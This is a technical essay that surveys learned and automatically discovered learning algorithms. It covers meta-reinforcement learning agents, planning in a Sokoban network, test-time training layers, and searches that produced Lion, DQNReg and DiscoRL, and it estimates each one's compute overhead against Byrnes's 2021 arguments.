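Learning from less data does not necessarily take less computation. The original program's network has about 35,000 weights, so acting and training take roughly 140,000 multiply-adds per step. The transformer takes about 3.3 million per step, or about 24 times as many, assuming it processes three tokens per step and reuses saved activations for earlier tokens. If it needs a tenth as many steps, its total is between two and three times as high. If it also reprocesses a 200-step context at every step instead of reusing activations, its total is several hundred times as high.

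### Adapting at human speed in a 3D world

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used meta-reinforcement learning on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Its agent, AdA, moves around a simulated 3D world in which objects follow hidden rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. The agent has to discover such rules by experiment and use them to reach a goal. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent keeps its memory between attempts.

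AdA has 353 million weights and a memory of 1,800 steps. It trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, while a program selected tasks at the limit of its current ability. Its score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players did. It failed at some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object to move another, which very rarely came up in training.

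AdA's training amounts to 100 to 420 years of continuous play, depending on whether a step means a video frame or one of the agent's decisions. After this training, AdA adapts to a new task in minutes.

These experiments also support Byrnes's doubts about plain recurrent networks. The Adaptive Agents Team found that a standard recurrent network of the same size could not adapt to these tasks, but adding an attention module recovered most of the transformer's performance.

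### How far learning transfers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since trained single networks on much more varied tasks. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) describe a 928-million-weight model trained on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. The model learned to predict what an expert would do in a new situation, given a shuffled set of past steps from the same task. A model trained this way can explore roughly as Thompson sampling does. When it has little data, it spreads probability over many actions and picks one at random from that distribution, and its choices narrow as it gets more data.

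They tested the model on 46 tasks it had not trained on, scoring random actions as 0% and an expert as 100%. After 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations, it scored 102% on driving tasks, 100% on a set of control problems, 92% on one set of building-control tasks and 78% on another. Without demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains but worse on two sets of robot tasks.

Some of this success requires little learning. On the training tasks in four domains, the model was close to expert level from its first episode, so its weights must already have held most of the solution. The new tasks also come from the same ten domains, and some are only variations on training tasks. The model can't be used in an entirely new domain, because it has a separate input and output module for each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls. Polubarov and colleagues also say its ability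 to explore is limited.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) compares a meta-trained transformer with two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action. All three received the same record of experience in a navigation task. The transformer did better, and often went straight to the reward after finding it once. The paper attributes this advantage to knowledge of such tasks that the transformer had gained in training and the Q-learning programs lacked.

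Other projects aim for wider transfer. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others, such as Mastermind and mazes, where a strategy copied from training would help little. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, which was trained on a vast number of randomly generated worlds but works only in worlds with a limited number of discrete states and actions.

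In ICR-RL, an ordinary program runs the reinforcement learning, and TabPFN, the network that learns from tables, estimates the value of each action from past experience. TabPFN never trained on reinforcement learning tasks, but it does only the part of the learning that it already does well.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game.

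The network has three layers, each a grid of small LSTMs with one for each square of the level. Neighbouring LSTMs exchange information, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move. It solves about 99% of ordinary levels. A version with plain LSTMs in place of the grids did worse.

The network also performs better when it can do more computation before moving. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for about ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it no new information, it solved roughly five percentage points more of the harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a similar network and noticed that it sometimes walked in circles before starting on a difficult level. Most of the circles disappeared when they gave it extra steps of computation, so the network had apparently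 learned to walk in circles to get more computation before starting.

Two studies from 2025 found plans in the activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could predict, from the activations for each square, whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different plan, the network often followed it. The network began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra thinking steps.

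*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, explains how the network builds a plan. For each square, certain activations represent a push in a particular direction. On each pass, the network's weights copy a strong activation to the next square along the path. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If a path runs into a wall, its activations weaken. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

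The network's planning resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem. Unlike an ordinary search program, which stores complete positions and examines them one by one, the network extends many paths at once and plans for each box separately. Training produced a form of search that suits a grid of connected cells and does not resemble a Turing machine.

### The computation needed to solve a level

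Each move takes roughly 130 million multiply-adds, estimated from the network's published size. About 440,000 of its 1.29 million weights are in the recurrent layers, and it applies these at each of 100 squares, three times per move.

For comparison, Orseau and colleagues reported in 2018 that LAMA, a general-purpose planning program, solved every one of 1,000 Sokoban levels of the same kind, examining an average of about 3,150 positions per level. The number of operations per position and the number of moves the network makes are both assumptions.

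| | Recurrent network | LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One move | One position |
| Units per level | 40 (assumed) | 3,150 |
| Operations per unit | 130 million | 10,000 (assumed) |
| Operations per level | 5.2 billion | 32 million |

On these assumptions, the network does about 160 times as much arithmetic as the LAMA planner. The ratio would be about 1,600 if LAMA needs 1,000 operations per position, and about 16 if it needs 100,000. A program written specially for Sokoban would probably need less computation than LAMA, which would raise the ratio. Ten extra thinking steps increase the network's total by a quarter.

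Spreading the training computation over many levels doesn't make the 2024 network more efficient than LAMA, because the network also uses more computation on each new level. It trained for about 2 billion steps, or around 10¹⁸ multiply-adds if training takes four times as much arithmetic as playing. LAMA could solve about 30 billion levels with that much computation. The network could still finish a level before LAMA if it ran on a graphics chip.

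### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with an explicit tree search, but the network can also choose a move without search, in one forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network on puzzles with a single best line of play. A simple classifier could use the network's activations to identify, with 92% accuracy, the player's best move after the opponent's reply. Disturbing the activations for the square involved in that later move also made the network much worse at finding the first move. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but only by a few moves and along a small number of lines.

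Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 270-million-weight transformer to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses search. Without search, the transformer played at grandmaster level in fast online games against people. It needs about 21 billion multiply-adds to evaluate one move, because it processes 79 tokens. Stockfish took about 50 milliseconds for each evaluation in the training data, or roughly 150 million instructions on one processor core. The transformer therefore does more than 100 times as much arithmetic to approximate the result of the search, though a processor instruction can include several operations.

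### Tree search, replay and value learning

The Sokoban network is the most direct evidence on Byrnes's question. It shows that training can produce something equivalent to a search, with an overhead of perhaps one to three orders of magnitude, which is consistent with Byrnes's guess. But the comparison favours the network in one respect, because its designers gave it a grid structure to match Sokoban's. A plain LSTM would probably have a larger overhead, if it learned to search at all.

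Replay learning depends mainly on memory. A transformer can look up its past experience directly, so it doesn't have to imitate a database as a plain LSTM would. Laskin and colleagues found that their transformer does attend to steps from several episodes earlier. But a transformer can store only a small amount of experience. One of the programs their transformer imitated kept 100,000 past steps for replay, while AdA can remember 1,800 and Polubarov and colleagues' model fewer than 4,096. With such a short memory, a network can learn a task only if it learns quickly.

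Byrnes also mentioned *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts the estimated value of a situation towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. *One for All* (2026) describes a proof that a transformer with linear attention can do this by gradient descent in its layers, much as it can fit a linear regression. The overhead could therefore be low, but the proof does not show whether large agents such as AdA learn to do this. According to *One for All*, researchers still have a limited understanding of why these networks generalise to new tasks.

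Byrnes's larger doubt was about a general learning algorithm, and no trained network is yet known to run one. Q-learning can start with no knowledge of a task and, given enough experience, learn almost any small one. The networks described here learn familiar kinds of task faster, but they may fail on tasks that are different enough. The best evidence of something more general comes from a bandit experiment by Laskin and colleagues, in which the good arms were nearly always odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test. The transformer that had imitated UCB still did almost as well as UCB itself, while a network trained by meta-reinforcement learning did much worse. But this was a small change to a simple game, and according to a 2026 argument, imitation can't reproduce learning that continues for a long time. Automated searches have found reinforcement learning rules that work on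 a wider range of tasks, but those rules run as explicit code.

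## Learning rules that engineers build into the network

Engineers can write an inner learner into the network instead of relying on gradient descent to find one. In a *test-time training layer*, the memory is a small model, and each new piece of input triggers a training step that changes the model's weights. The outer algorithm trains the rest of the network as usual. These layers do little unnecessary arithmetic, but the early ones ran slowly because their steps came in an order that graphics chips handle badly.

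### Two updates by hand

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built such layers into language models. The layer turns each token into a key, a target and a query. The small model tries to predict the target from the key, and the layer then adjusts the model to reduce its squared error:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

Here W is the small model's weights, x_t is token number *t*, η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error.

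In the simplest case, the model has a single weight W and predicts W × key, so the gradient is 2 × (prediction − target) × key. Suppose W starts at 1 and the step size is 0.05. The first token has a key of 1 and a target of 2. The model predicts 1, the gradient is −2, and W rises to 1.1. The second token has a key of 2 and a target of 3. The model predicts 2.2, the gradient is −3.2, and W rises to 1.26. If the second token's query is also 2, the layer outputs 2.52, which is closer to the target of 3 than the 2.2 predicted before the update.

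People wrote this rule, and outer training sets everything else: the starting weight, the matrices that produce the keys, targets and queries, and a formula that gives each token its own step size. In this way, outer training learns what the inner rule should store. It works backwards through the inner updates, taking gradients of gradients, and its only objective is to predict the next token well.

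Researchers call the changing numbers *fast weights*, although they behave like activations because the network computes them again for each text. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes resetting them to their learned starting values between sequences, so nothing the layer learns from one text carries over to the next.

Sun and colleagues treat each text as a small dataset, so ordinary language-model training provides one learning problem per document. These layers therefore don't need a special collection of learning problems, as TabPFN does.

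### Too few operations at a time

An early form of the method was very slow. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) reports a slowdown of twice the batch size times the number of training iterations. With the standard 10 iterations and a batch of 32, a prediction takes 640 times as long as usual. The work aimed mainly to make models more robust, rather than fast.

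The 2024 layers need only one small update per token, but no update can start until the previous one finishes. Sun and colleagues removed most of this delay by computing gradients 16 at a time, all from the weights at the start of each group. In the example above, both gradients would use the starting weight of 1, giving −2 and −4, and W would end at 1.3 instead of 1.26. The second gradient doesn't reflect what the model learned from the first token, but a chip can compute the two together.

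The group size affects quality as well as speed. Sun and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better. When a model with 125 million parameters computed all the gradients for 2,048 tokens at once, its perplexity was 14.05. Computing them in groups of 16 tokens reduced it to 12.35.

The special units in a graphics chip multiply whole matrices, but the layer still produced its gradients one by one, so grouping alone did not make it fast. Sun and colleagues rearranged the algebra so that a few matrix products give the final weights and all 16 outputs without computing each gradient separately. This version does slightly more arithmetic but trained more than five times faster on Google's chips. With a context of 2,048 tokens, a network with a linear inner model then took 0.27 seconds per training step,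 compared with 0.30 for a transformer.

When the inner model was a two-layer network, the layer made better use of long texts, but its running time grew much more than the amount of arithmetic did. Sun and colleagues left open whether such layers would ever be worth the extra time.

### Updating once every few thousand tokens

*Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found that many previous test-time training layers used less than 5% of a graphics chip's peak arithmetic speed. These layers updated their fast weights every 16 or 64 tokens, and the chip spent most of its time moving those weights in and out of memory.

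A short calculation shows why. Suppose the chip multiplies a square matrix of fast weights, with *h* rows and columns, by a group of *b* tokens. The number of operations for each byte it moves is at best:

b / (1 + 2b/h)

An H100 chip can do about 290 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. With *h* = 1,024 and groups of 16 tokens, the formula gives 15.5 operations per byte, or about 5% of what the chip could do. With groups of 2,048 tokens it gives about 410, so memory no longer limits the speed. The matrix also has to be large, because with *h* = 64 even groups of 2,048 tokens give fewer than 32 operations per byte.

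Zhang and colleagues therefore update the fast weights once per chunk of at least 2,048 tokens, and in one experiment once per million tokens. This raised utilisation to as much as 70% on an A100 chip, with a few dozen lines of ordinary code instead of custom chip routines. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) identifies the same problem in the older layers and builds on this method by adding a second set of weights as a stable reference during the updates.

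Large chunks also make a better learning rule practical. Zhang and colleagues' best language models use Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of an update across directions. Each Muon update takes five rounds of matrix multiplication. In their 3-billion-parameter model, with chunks of 4,096 tokens, these rounds add about 30% to the layer's other arithmetic. If the layer updated every 16 tokens, the rounds would take 80 times as much arithmetic as everything else in the layer.

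However, the layer ignores the order of tokens within a chunk and, when predicting text, can't use a chunk until it has processed all of it. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues add ordinary attention over a sliding window of recent tokens. With a linear memory of the same size, their language model still did worse than a model that updated at every token. It did better once they gave it a larger, nonlinear memory and Muon.

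### Speed and quality against ordinary attention

Zhang and colleagues compared their layers with full attention on two tasks. In one, the network reads 48 pictures of an object and then draws it from new angles. The other is language modelling, with models of 3 billion parameters. The retrieval scores are averages over three tests in which the model must find one piece of information hidden in a long text.

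| Test | Context, tokens | Full attention | Large-chunk layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the pictures | 196,608 | 16.1 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Drawing new views | 196,608 | 2.3 per second | 38.7 per second |
| Picture quality, decibels (higher is better) | 196,608 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| Training speed on text, tokens per second | 32,768 | 4,100 | 4,300 |
| Retrieval from text | 4,096 | 99.5% | 98.1% |
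| Retrieval from text | 16,384 | 96.9% | 79.1% |
| Retrieval from text | 32,768 | 91.2% | 48.0% |

On pictures, the inner learner is more than ten times as fast and almost as good. The pictures overlap a great deal, so a fixed-size memory can summarise them without losing much. But a text may contain a number that appears only once, and the memory has to summarise the text before anyone asks for that number. The good retrieval score at 4,096 tokens is weak evidence about the memory, because the attention window covers all of them.

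Differences in storage help explain the results at 32,768 tokens. By a rough count, full attention stores about 5 billion numbers for a text of that length in a model of this shape. The fast weights hold about 177 million, and the attention window adds about 630 million. The large-chunk layers still outscored two rival designs with compressed memories on retrieval, which scored 28.4% and 13.3%.

In end-to-end test-time training, which Arnuv Tandon and colleagues published in December 2025, a transformer with a sliding attention window keeps training some of its layers as it reads. It trains them to predict the next token of the text, without a separate memory task. Outer training prepares the starting weights for this. At 3 billion parameters, the model's predictions improved with longer contexts as much as a full-attention model's did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention at 128,000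 tokens.

### Solving the inner problem exactly

A gradient step only moves the memory towards a good solution. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, designed a layer that finds the best linear memory for everything read so far, and does so again at every token. In the earlier example, the keys were 1 and 2 and the targets 2 and 3. The layer keeps two running totals, the sum of key × target (1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8) and the sum of squared keys (1 + 4 = 5). The best weight is 8 / 5 = 1.6, while two gradient steps had reached only 1.26. (The actual layer also adds a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, and it gradually forgets old tokens.)

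With many inputs, the division becomes a system of equations. An earlier version of the layer could only process tokens one after another, so training made poor use of the chips. The 2025 version solves the system with the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in a series of steps. The part of each step that takes the most computation has the same form as linear attention, for which fast code already existed.

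With *k* solver steps, the layer does roughly *k* times as much arithmetic as linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues tested models with 15 and 30 steps. Despite the extra arithmetic, a one-billion-parameter model trained at a competitive speed on an H100 and generated text about as fast as the models it was compared with. During generation, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so extra arithmetic on data that has already arrived adds little time.

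Full attention does more arithmetic per token as the text grows, while this layer does the same amount at any length. By a rough count, with 30 steps and keys of 128 numbers, the layer does less arithmetic than full attention once the text is longer than about 2,000 tokens. The layer can also stop early when a token's equations are easy to solve.

At sizes up to a billion parameters, MesaNet had lower perplexity than transformers and the other recurrent networks tested. Its advantage came from tokens early in each text, while transformers were better at predicting later tokens and recalling details from the context.

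### Titans, Hope and the cost of private weights

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs from Google that give the inner learner more to control. One of them, *Titans*, uses a neural network as its memory and changes it more when an input is surprising, meaning that the input produces a large gradient. It also learns how quickly to forget. After fine-tuning, *Titans* answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a test that scatters the relevant facts through a million tokens of text. It trains slightly more slowly per token than the fastest recurrent networks.

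*Nested Learning* presents Hope, a successor to Titans. In Titans, the matrices that produce keys and targets are fixed once outer training ends, whereas Hope produces the keys, targets and step sizes with additional memory modules that also change as the model reads. Some other parts of the network update after short stretches of text and others after long ones. Hope scored above 90% on the same test at 10 million tokens, again after fine-tuning, but transformers remained better at recalling details from short contexts.

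These experiments used small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, although Hope's developers also converted an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model into one that updates some of its own layers.

Fast weights are also harder to serve to many users at once, because they differ for every user. An ordinary model has one set of weights, so the chip can read them once and apply them to hundreds of users' tokens together. When the chip uses fast weights to generate one token for one user, the formula above gives only about one operation per byte, however large the chunks were while the model was reading. Full attention has a similar problem with its stored keys and values, which gets worse as the text grows. But Hope can change almost all of its parameters for each user, which leaves few for users to share.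 The essay suggests that companies will first use such methods where many people can share one updated model.

### Writing the update in one step

Another approach is to train a second network that reads new material and directly outputs a change to the first network's weights. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, does this for documents. LoRA stores a weight change compactly as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a change of rank 8 takes about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

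Ordinary fine-tuning would take much more computation for each document. Each pass over the text takes about three multiply-adds per weight for each token, so 20 passes take about 60. The second network takes about one if it is as large as the first and reads the document once. It also needs less memory, because fine-tuning must keep the activations from every layer until it has computed the gradients. The method is another case of amortisation and, as with TabPFN, the second network may fail on material unlike anything in its training data.

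### What a hand-written learner shows about overhead

Not counting Muon, Zhang and colleagues' layer takes about three multiply-adds per fast weight for each token. Training a separate model takes the same amount, so the layer's run-time overhead in arithmetic is close to 1. Earlier layers whose rules needed similarly little arithmetic used less than a twentieth of the chip's computing capacity, because even a hand-written inner learner is slow unless engineers arrange its steps to suit the hardware.

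By contrast, an inner learner that gradient descent finds inside a transformer has good utilisation, because the transformer's large matrix products suit the chip, but much of its arithmetic may be unnecessary, as it was in the small transformer that learned linear regression. Outer training is unlikely to fix poor utilisation or unnecessary arithmetic by itself, because it rewards accurate predictions regardless of running time.

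### Two expectations from 2021

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expected people to write the learning rules of advanced AI. When asked about GPT-3, Byrnes said the most likely way to turn it into a human-level system was for someone to add a mechanism that updates its weights as it runs. The converted Llama model roughly follows this plan.

One commenter, who had read a draft, thought the essay relied too heavily on what networks looked like at the time. The commenter saw no reason why an inner algorithm couldn't eventually change weights too, and expected outer training to shape how it did so, much as evolution shaped the brain. Another comment in the discussion proposed testing this by seeing whether deployed systems continue with gradient descent at a lower learning rate or use a different update mechanism found by meta-training, and predicted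 the latter.

Test-time training falls between the two. People chose gradient descent, the size of the groups, the form of the memory and the use of Muon, while outer training set the targets, the starting point and the step sizes. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, switching from one large group to groups of 16 lowered perplexity by 1.70, while learned step sizes lowered it by 0.36. That comparison supports Byrnes, but it doesn't measure the effect of the learned keys and targets, which were present in both cases.

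Byrnes replied to the commenter that a learning algorithm counts as human design if people supplied most of its information and can explain why it learns. Zhang and colleagues' image model meets only the second condition. Anyone who reads the code can see why the layer learns, but outer training sets the starting values of 84 million fast weights, which hold far more information than a few dozen lines of code. Hope fits the commenter's view better, because outer training also shapes the modules that control each update.

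The evidence on efficiency supports Byrnes more clearly. People were able to find the rearranged algebra, the large chunks and the fast way of solving MesaNet's equations because they knew which learning algorithm the layer was running.

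## Learning rules found by automated search and written out as code

An automated search can return a formula or a short program instead of a trained network. The result runs directly as code, so it has no run-time overhead. Since 2020, such searches have rediscovered backpropagation, improved a standard reinforcement learning method and produced Lion, an optimizer that needs less memory than the hand-written rule it evolved from. People still supplied much of each algorithm and often had to simplify what the search returned.

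### Which algorithms suit automated design

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argued that automated design works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier is a good example, because a search can run it millions of times and it needs a huge number of details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. Automated design suits learning algorithms less well, because they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and they rest on a few general principles that people can understand and program.

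But simplicity also helps a search, because a simple algorithm has a short description. A search can save computation by testing candidates on small problems, as long as the best ones also work on large problems. Byrnes doubted that this would be possible for a human-level learner, since a single trial might take weeks or more.

Byrnes also accepted that the argument about efficiency would not apply to a search over assembly code, the processor's own instructions, because it would avoid the overhead of doing everything by matrix multiplication. Byrnes thought such a search was infeasible, but one has since worked on a very small scale. In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to write assembly code and found faster routines for sorting very short lists. Those routines are only a few dozen instructions long. Searches for learning algorithms use larger building blocks, such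 as adding two lists of numbers, and an ordinary compiler produces the assembly code.

### Starting from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms. Each candidate program has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes a prediction and one that learns from the correct answer. The programs can use 65 mathematical operations, all of a kind taught by the end of high school. None of these operations computes a derivative. The search starts with empty programs, then repeatedly picks a few at random, copies the best of them with a random change and deletes the oldest program in the population.

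Good programs are rare. Even when Real and colleagues allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the program's length, just one random program in 10 million did better at linear regression than a hand-written one. On another simple task, about one in a trillion did.

In a similarly restricted search, the programs had to imitate small neural networks with random weights. When there was only one network to imitate, the evolved program simply contained that network's weights. When there were many, no fixed weights would work for all of them, and the search produced a 14-instruction program that learns by backpropagation. A network has to learn in the fruit game for the same reason.

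Real and colleagues then removed most of the restrictions and ran the search on up to 10,000 processes for five days. The best program distinguished pairs of image categories with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs, scaled every gradient to the same length and summed its weights during training. Researchers had already invented similar techniques. The program did not match the best methods of the time because the search space couldn't express convolution, which good image classifiers relied on.

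The evolved code was also hard to read and reuse. Sometimes an unrelated expression happened to produce a good learning rate on the training tasks, and people had to find it and replace it with a number they could adjust.

### How much information a search supplies

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for only one part of a learning algorithm, the loss function, which is the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. Each candidate combined up to 20 operations. They tested each one by using it to train an agent on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The search used 300 processors for about 72 hours and evaluated around 20,000 candidates.

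The search started from random formulas and, using two tasks, rediscovered temporal-difference learning. With the pole task alone, it found almost the same formula, but without the discount that makes later rewards count for less.

A second search started from DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. It found a formula called DQNReg:

loss = δ² + 0.1 × Q

Here Q is the network's estimate of an action's value, and δ is the difference between that estimate and its target. DQN uses δ² alone and tends to overestimate action values. The extra term penalises high estimates, so with a fixed target the loss is lowest when Q is 0.05 below the target. DQNReg beat DQN on all four Atari games reported, scoring 65,516 on Road Runner against DQN's 39,544, although the search had used no games with images. The extra term adds only one multiplication and one addition per training example.

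A commenter asked Byrnes why this search didn't count as evolution inventing temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that anyone running the final algorithm would first have to write "probably many thousands of lines" of code based on human knowledge. The search supplied only the loss function, which Byrnes estimated contains at most 104 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Co-Reyes and colleagues had also deliberately chosen a search language that could express existing algorithms.

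The estimate of 104 bits may be too low. Filling 20 places from a choice of 26 operations takes about 94 bits, and choosing the inputs to each operation could roughly double that. But DQNReg adds only two operations to DQN's formula, which take about 20 bits to specify. Thousands of lines of code contain hundreds of thousands of bits even when compressed, so Byrnes was right that people did most of the design. The Road Runner result shows that 20 well-chosen bits can still be valuable.

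### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked for a better *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. They started from AdamW, a version of the widely used Adam. For each weight, Adam stores running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the change.

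The search led to Lion, which stores only one running average, m. For a weight w with gradient g, each step is:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The learning rate η sets the step size, and λ controls weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Suppose m is −0.1 and g is 0.5. The weighted sum is −0.09 + 0.05 = −0.04, so u is −1. Ignoring decay, the weight rises by η. Plain gradient descent would have lowered it, because the latest gradient is positive. The rule then updates m to −0.094.

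With 7 billion weights and four bytes per number, Adam's two averages per weight take 56 gigabytes and Lion's one takes 28. Chen and colleagues needed at least 16 chips to train one image model with AdamW but only 8 with Lion. Lion's training steps were also usually 2% to 15% faster.

Even after software had removed the redundant statements, the program that the search returned still took the arcsine of each gradient and computed a hyperbolic cosine that had no effect on the result. Chen and colleagues deleted these steps and recognised that dividing m by √(m²) gives the sign of m. They also noticed that the program needed only one of its two stored variables, which accounts for the memory saving.

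The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days on Google's second-generation TPUs. Each test ran for up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger. Many programs that did well on the small tests did worse on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues retested promising candidates at 10 and then 100 times the scale.

If Lion makes training 5% faster, it will have saved as much computation as the search used after about 60,000 chip-days of training, or roughly twelve ten-day runs on 512 chips. On newer chips this would take fewer chip-days, because each chip does more computation per day.

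Lion improved the accuracy of some image models by up to two percentage points. Language models with up to 7.5 billion weights predicted text no better during training with Lion than with another standard optimizer, though they were slightly better at in-context learning. Lion's advantage also shrinks with small batches. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate search that also produced updates based on the sign, but kept some of Adam's other terms. That search tested its candidates on runs of only 500 steps.

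### Rules that stay neural networks

Researchers can also represent the learning rule as a neural network and train its weights. This makes the rule more flexible but harder to read, and running it sometimes takes more compute. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to learn an optimizer.

VeLO limits its computation by working at two levels. For each weight matrix, an LSTM with 512 units generates the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units, which then computes the change to each individual weight. Assuming the tiny network receives about 30 inputs, it needs around 140 multiply-adds per weight, roughly ten times as many operations as Adam. Computing the gradient takes about three multiply-adds per weight for every token, so with a batch of 1,000 tokens VeLO adds only about 5% to the arithmetic. Memory is a bigger drawback, because VeLO needs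 about twice as much as Adam.

Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 40 times as many as the search for Lion. Metz and colleagues tested it on 83 small tasks against Adam with a tuned learning rate. On about half, Adam needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss. VeLO was unreliable on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) reports an independent evaluation on a different benchmark, where VeLO was no faster than its competitors and still had a setting that needed tuning.

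Learned rules have done better in reinforcement learning. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, which replaces the hand-written loss function with a neural network. Hundreds of agents learn with the same rule, each in its own environment, and gradient descent adjusts the rule so that the agents perform better. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance, some of which turned out to anticipate large rewards.

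*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57, the version trained on 57 Atari games, averaged 13.86 over the middle half of the games, on a scale where a human player scores 1. Earlier hand-designed rules had scored lower. Disco57 also worked in environments it had never trained on, including the dungeon game NetHack, and Disco103, which trained on more varied environments, did better still. An earlier rule, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020), had reached a "non-trivial" level on Atari after training only on toy environments.

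Discovering a rule takes a lot of computation, because the search has to trace the rule's effect through each agent's learning. But Oh and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their search found its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary experiments on the 57 games.

In 2021, Byrnes considered it significant that no automated search for learning algorithms had produced state-of-the-art results. One such search, DiscoRL, has since done so, with a rule that people can't write down as an equation. People wrote the rest of the system, including the agents' architecture and the procedure that trains them.

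| Rule | Form | Computation for the search | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQNReg | Formula | 300 processors for 3 days | One extra multiplication and addition per example |
| Lion | Short program | 3,000 TPU-days | Half of Adam's stored numbers |
| VeLO | Neural network | 120,000 TPU-days | About ten times Adam's arithmetic (estimated) |

### Language models as programmers

The searches for DQNReg and Lion changed programs at random. A language model can make more sensible changes because it has learned from existing code and research papers. In AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with improving matrix multiplication methods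 that no one had improved in over 50 years.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for new learning algorithms, starting with *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a method for learning games with hidden information, such as poker. The program plays against itself and records its *regret* for each action, which is how much better that action would have done than its current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities become 75%, 25% and 0%. The final strategy is an average over all the rounds of play.

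AlphaEvolve could rewrite the code that accumulates regrets, turns them into probabilities and averages the strategies. It tested each version on four small games by measuring *exploitability*, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain. The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, was tested on those four games and 14 others, and had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18.

Three changes accounted for most of this success: VAD-CFR leaves the first 500 of its 1,000 rounds out of the average, quickly discounts negative regrets, and uses predictions of how regrets will change. It also raises positive regrets to the power of 1.5, which would turn the 75% and 25% in the example into 84% and 16%. Without the 500-round delay, exploitability on the new games was typically about 100 times higher.

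Other parts of the program mattered only for the games used in the search. Li and colleagues removed them to make a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR. Compared with the original, WOP-CFR's exploitability was typically about six times higher on the four training games but 24% lower on the new ones. As with Lion, people improved the result by reading the code and deciding what to keep.

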